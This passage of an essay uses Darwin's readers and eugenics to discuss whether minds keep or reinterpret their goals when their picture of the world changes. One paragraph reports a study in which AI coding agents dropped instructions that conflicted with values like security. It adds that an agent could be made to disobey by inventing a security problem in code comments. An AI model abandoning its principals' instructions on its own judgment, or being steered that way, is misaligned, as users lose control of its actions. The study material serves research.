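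Darwin's readers are relevant to this debate because they came to understand something important about nature, and some of them then recommended cruel policies. But the conclusion depends on why they did so.

If the theory of evolution led Galton and Schallmayer to value the line of descent above living people, the critics are right that learning can change goals, at least in human beings. But these men's values would then have changed for the worse, which is awkward for the more hopeful critics. Those critics could reply that the eugenists were misled by mistakes, since they had no good evidence that poverty was hereditary, and that a mind with a fuller understanding would have noticed the mistakes. This is a reasonable defence for policies but a weaker one for values, because many geneticists rejected the science of the eugenics movement and kept its ideal.

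A clear case of value reinterpretation would count against assuming that a mind will keep its goal as it learns. Bostrom says that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. Such a case would not refute the orthogonality thesis, however, because a mind with an unchanging goal could still be possible.

If the eugenists were only updating their means, they did what Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to do, which is to revise its subgoals when it learns something new. The harm would then have come from false beliefs combined with ordinary wishes, such as wanting healthy grandchildren. This is more encouraging in one respect, because better information could have prevented the harm. But it also means a machine with exactly the goals its makers intended could do great damage if it was wrong about the facts.

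### Whether rationalization would make the episode useless

If Darwin's readers were only defending interests they already had, they were not reinterpreting their values, and the episode might seem to offer no evidence about what happens to values when a picture of the world changes.

Many people in this history are not evidence of how Darwinism affects values. This is true of a manufacturer who defended his profits from the Bible and ignored Darwin, and also of a mill owner who quoted Darwin but mainly wanted a low poor rate. The mill owner's interest was in money, which the theory of evolution did not affect. Similarly, physics students' tastes in art do not depend on classical physics, so, as one sceptic observed in a discussion of the orthogonality thesis, those tastes do not usually change after a course on quantum mechanics.

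A commitment that survives a change in someone's picture of the world is informative only if the person believed the new theory and the theory removed something the commitment had depended on. The ranking of races comes closest to meeting both conditions. Morton had tied it to separate creation, while Haeckel accepted evolution and still put Europeans at the top. But these were different men, and Haeckel may never have based his own ranking on separate creation. The ranking did survive among scientists as a group, perhaps because younger ones learned it alongside the new theory. To show that one person kept the ranking through the change, a historian would need to find someone who had argued for it from separate creation, then gave up separate creation and still ranked the races the same way.

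Rationalization can also show how people choose between possible translations of a value. De Blanc selects the map φ by comparing the two ontologies, without using the utility function. His search program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve, and he kept the one with the best score. A person with an interest to defend could instead try several readings of a new theory and keep the one that favours his old policy. Hunt did something like this when he rejected a single human origin but welcomed Vogt's theory of descent from three kinds of ape. This habit is relevant to understanding how people carry values from one ontology to another, even though it is a poor model for a machine.

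*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a related bias in AI coding agents, though the experiment did not involve a change in their picture of the world. It gave three models instructions that conflicted with other values and pressured them through comments in the code. The agents readily dropped instructions that went against values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. Someone could therefore get an agent to disobey its instructions by inventing a security problem. Justifying an interest by appealing to values that human listeners already hold works in much the same way. The experiment covered only three pairs of values and could not establish with confidence why the agents drifted from their instructions.

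A rationalization may not remain just a rationalization, either. If Cushman is right about invented reasons, an excuse someone adopted in 1870 could help explain how his values had changed by 1880.

### How far the comparison goes

De Blanc's agent has one utility function, whereas the British public was millions of people. Public opinion, like the outlook of the Ethnological Society, can become harsher even if no individual's values change, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. A historian who wants a closer parallel to the agent has to study individuals over time, and few people left as full a record as Darwin or Galton.

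Even for Galton, historians can only compare what he wrote at different times, and his first essay on the subject came six years after the *Origin*. He left nothing like a utility function, the kind of written goal that an engineer could compare before and after a machine's ontology changed. Dai is not sure that people have utility functions at all. If they don't, there may be no definite answer to whether Galton's later patriotism was his old value in new terms or a different value with the same name.

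In the corridor, the agent's goal does not affect how many places it discovers. Darwin's readers were in a different situation if Young is right that Malthus's political economy helped shape the theory of natural selection. In that case, the fit between the theory and their interests would not show how they had translated their values.

It is also hard to say by what standard a change of values is for the worse. People whose values have changed usually judge the change by their new values, and Galton thought his were an advance. Most readers today would disagree with him for good reasons, but those reasons come from their own values, not from the theory of evolution.

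Finally, historians study Galton and Schallmayer because of what eugenics later led to, so they are not a random sample of the people who accepted Darwin's theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 educated people accepted the theory and 20 of them came to value the stock above the person. If historians remember 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 980, then three-quarters of the people in the history books changed their values, compared with 2 per cent of everyone who accepted the theory.
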